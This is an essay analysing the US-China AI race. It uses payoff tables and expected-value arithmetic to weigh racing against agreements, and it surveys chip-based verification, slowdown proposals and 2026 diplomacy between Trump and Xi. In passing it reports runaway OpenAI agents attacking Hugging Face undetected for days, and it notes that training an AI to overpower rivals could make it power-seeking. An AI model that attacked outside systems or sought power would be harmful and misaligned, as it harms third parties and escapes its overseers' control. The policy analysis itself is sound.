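| View of the race | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
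| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| Winning also brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| Cooperation has extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back |

If the rival races, racing is the better choice in every row, so the rows differ only in what a country should do if the rival holds back. In the second row, a mutual race is more dangerous, but the dilemma remains because each country still gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant choice in the third row. It is still never worse than holding back, though, and it is better if the rival races.

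Their argument therefore depends on the last row, where they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. They expect the two countries to gain from developing safety methods together, preventing misuse and lowering the risk of war. A sceptic can agree with them about the dangers of a race and still doubt that two hostile governments would achieve these gains.

The paper could have reached the stag hunt more directly. It lowers the payoff when both countries race because racing is dangerous, but a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. If that danger cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, joint restraint would be better than racing alone even without extra benefits from cooperation.

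So which game people see depends mostly on what they expect a lone winner to get. Those who expect it to control its AI and dominate its rival see a prisoner's dilemma. Those who think it could easily lose control, or would gain only a few months' advantage, see a stag hunt. Two people who agree about China's intentions can therefore still disagree about racing. Mateusz quotes a more extreme view, that the contest is a "suicide race" in which both countries lose as soon as either finishes. A government that fully believed this would have nothing to gain by racing, even if its rival raced.

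A stag hunt can still end in a race if the two countries don't trust each other. With the payoffs in the last row, a country does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival will too is above one-third. Below that, it does better by racing, even if it would prefer joint restraint.

Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the first row, the payoff for racing alone is 1 higher than for joint restraint, so a penalty greater than 1 would remove the incentive to race alone. Economic sanctions are the obvious candidate, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for making them strong enough. The threat of sabotage could also act as a penalty, but they think it would work only for a while, because better methods would eventually let developers do without huge, exposed data centres. A country might also train its AI to outwit and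 overpower a hostile state, which could make the AI itself more inclined to seek power. They are undecided about whether sabotage threats are worth the risk of war, and recommend cooperation with much more confidence.

### How reliable would an agreement have to be?

An example shows how much trust an agreement would need. Suppose Washington values a safe American victory at 1, a safe Chinese victory at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. If both countries race, the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing is then worth

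0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.60

Under an agreement that holds, both countries go more slowly and share the gains. Suppose Washington values a safe shared outcome at 0.8 and the risk of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. The agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If China cheats, the United States notices late and has only a 30 percent chance of winning, with the same 30 percent risk as in an open race. That outcome is worth

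0.7 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.36

If *q* is the probability that the agreement holds, signing is better than racing when

0.72*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*) > 0.60

So *q* has to be above about 67 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of racing | Value of the agreement if China cheats | Agreement must hold with a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.36 | 67% |
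| Race has a 50% risk of catastrophe | 0.43 | 0.26 | 38% |
| Race has a 10% risk of catastrophe | 0.77 | 0.46 | No agreement is good enough |
| US has a 60% chance of winning the race | 0.50 | 0.36 | 40% |
| US has a 95% chance of winning the race | 0.68 | 0.36 | 88% |
| A safe Chinese victory is worth 0 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 69% |
| US catches cheating early and has a 60% chance of winning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 45% |

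Whether an agreement is better than racing depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If the risk of catastrophe is below about 16 percent, racing is better than even a perfect agreement. If the risk is 50 percent, the United States should sign even an agreement that is more likely to fail than to hold.

The value assigned to a Chinese victory makes little difference. Treating it as no better than a catastrophe raises the required probability by only two percentage points. Because China might win the race too, fear of a Chinese victory is also a reason to want a reliable agreement. Anyone who argues for racing out of that fear needs to show that America would very probably win.

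Inspections help even if they can't prevent cheating. In the last row, China is just as free to cheat, but the United States finds out soon enough to get back into the race. That lowers the required probability from 67 to 45 percent. A large American lead in chips would help in the same way, since it would let American labs recover faster.

China would do its own calculation. Suppose it uses the same values in reverse and has a 20 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.31 to China, far less than the 0.72 it would get from an agreement that split the gains equally. But suppose the agreement locked in the American lead and left China no better off than a safe American victory would. The agreement would then be worth 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, to China, which would prefer to race because 0.27 is less than 0.31.

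A permanent American advantage in chips would protect the United States against cheating, but it would make the agreement worse for China. Washington could relax its chip controls in stages, as inspections proved reliable. If the inspections failed early, the United States would still have most of its advantage.

The example leaves out other countries and treats the agreement as a single decision. Two governments could start with a small agreement that either could cancel if the other cheated, which would take much less trust than a full halt.

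### What inspectors would have to check

Modern AI needs physical equipment that inspectors can count. *Against racing to AGI* notes that frontier development may continue to need large groups of chips, which are fairly easy to monitor. The table shows how inspectors could check an agreement and what they might miss.

| What they would check | How they could do it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
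| Chips | Record each one at the factory and find it again in a data centre | Smuggled chips, old stock and undeclared factories |
| Data centres | Study satellite pictures and electricity use, then visit | Small sites and capacity rented in other countries |
| Large training runs | Examine records of what the chips did and repeat parts of the work | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| New methods | Interview researchers and read their papers | Ideas that people pass on in conversation |

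Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the amount that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that during training. The length of a run is therefore

days = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A cheater with 100,000 chips could finish the banned training run in 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take more than nine months, and with 1,000 almost eight years.

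ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. If inspectors found 99 percent of them, China could use the missing 27,000 to complete a banned run in about three and a half months. Those chips would need roughly 40 megawatts of power, which is normal for a commercial data centre, so satellite pictures wouldn't reveal them. If the ban applied only to runs ten times larger, the same chips would need almost three years to complete one, and spies or whistleblowers would have much more time to discover it. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce against the largest projects.

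Inspectors' jobs would get harder every year as training methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, after three years China would need only 1,000 hidden chips to do what takes 27,000 today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit on training compute, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. An agreement on training runs is therefore better suited to delaying AI than to stopping it permanently.

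Training is also getting harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. An inspector who saw only that the chips were busy couldn't tell training from serving customers, and would need to know whether the developer was using the answers to change the model. Developers would be reluctant to share records showing this, because the records could also reveal how they build their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a central research problem in how inspectors can confirm that a developer is following the rules without learning its secrets.

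Waiting would make some of these checks harder. A few foreign companies make most of the parts in advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many of these chips China has. As China builds more of its own, those estimates will become less accurate.

Nuclear treaties began with what each country could check from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but each doubted that it could measure the other's explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

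The same approach could work for AI, starting with the largest data centres and adding smaller ones as inspection methods improve. But the 1963 treaty didn't stop the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground. Developers could likewise move their work to smaller sites, though this would at least slow them down, because fewer chips take longer to finish a training run.

### Who wants to slow down?

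The best-known proposal came from Anthropic, an American company near the front of the race. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 12, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment.

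Evaluators who work inside a lab could learn what is happening there, and their experience would be useful to treaty inspectors. But a company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave. The later steps also depend on China, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has endorsed a general slowdown without it.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, said in 2023 that America had to "move fastest". On November 22 he published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence and that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so on its own it would be the unilateral restraint that supporters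 of racing warn about.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their governments described the deal in almost the same words, except that the U.S. called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it an AI dialogue. Both said its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

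The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose runaway American agents attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. Washington could use the channel to explain, but only after the agents' developer had noticed the attack and told officials. OpenAI didn't detect the July attack until six days after it ended. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

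Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" despite the deal, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while most tests suggest six to nine months. Overestimating the lead matters because a president who thinks victory is almost certain will demand a much more reliable agreement. In the example above, raising America's chance of winning from 80 to 95 percent raised the required probability that the agreement would hold from 67 to 88 percent. Trump also said he didn't want to "open it up" to China, but inspections would require both countries to open up at least a little.

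Beijing has refused to slow down too. It had rejected Amodei's proposal earlier that month, seeing it as an attempt to keep China behind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue on November 10. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be a useful start because it gives away little about how to build a better model. It would also help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which they would have to do before setting a limit.

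Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day new American limits on China's remote access to chips took effect. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back at the regional summit in the same city, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

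The meeting's main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of the new understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

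The understanding may also be easy to satisfy without changing much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still be "involved". The understanding also puts no limit on how fast either country develops AI. AsiaOne reports that when Bessent described the understanding to CNBC, he also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

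On November 20 Trump went a little further and said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. His statement was still a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. At the same briefing he said he would be comfortable selling China no chips at all.

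The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, which is scheduled for December 14 and 15 (The Insider, *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20*, 2026). Trade may take up much of their time, because their tariff truce runs out on January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to agree on than AI or chips, and that early successes there could build trust. On AI, the most useful next step would be a written list of which incidents each country must report and how quickly.
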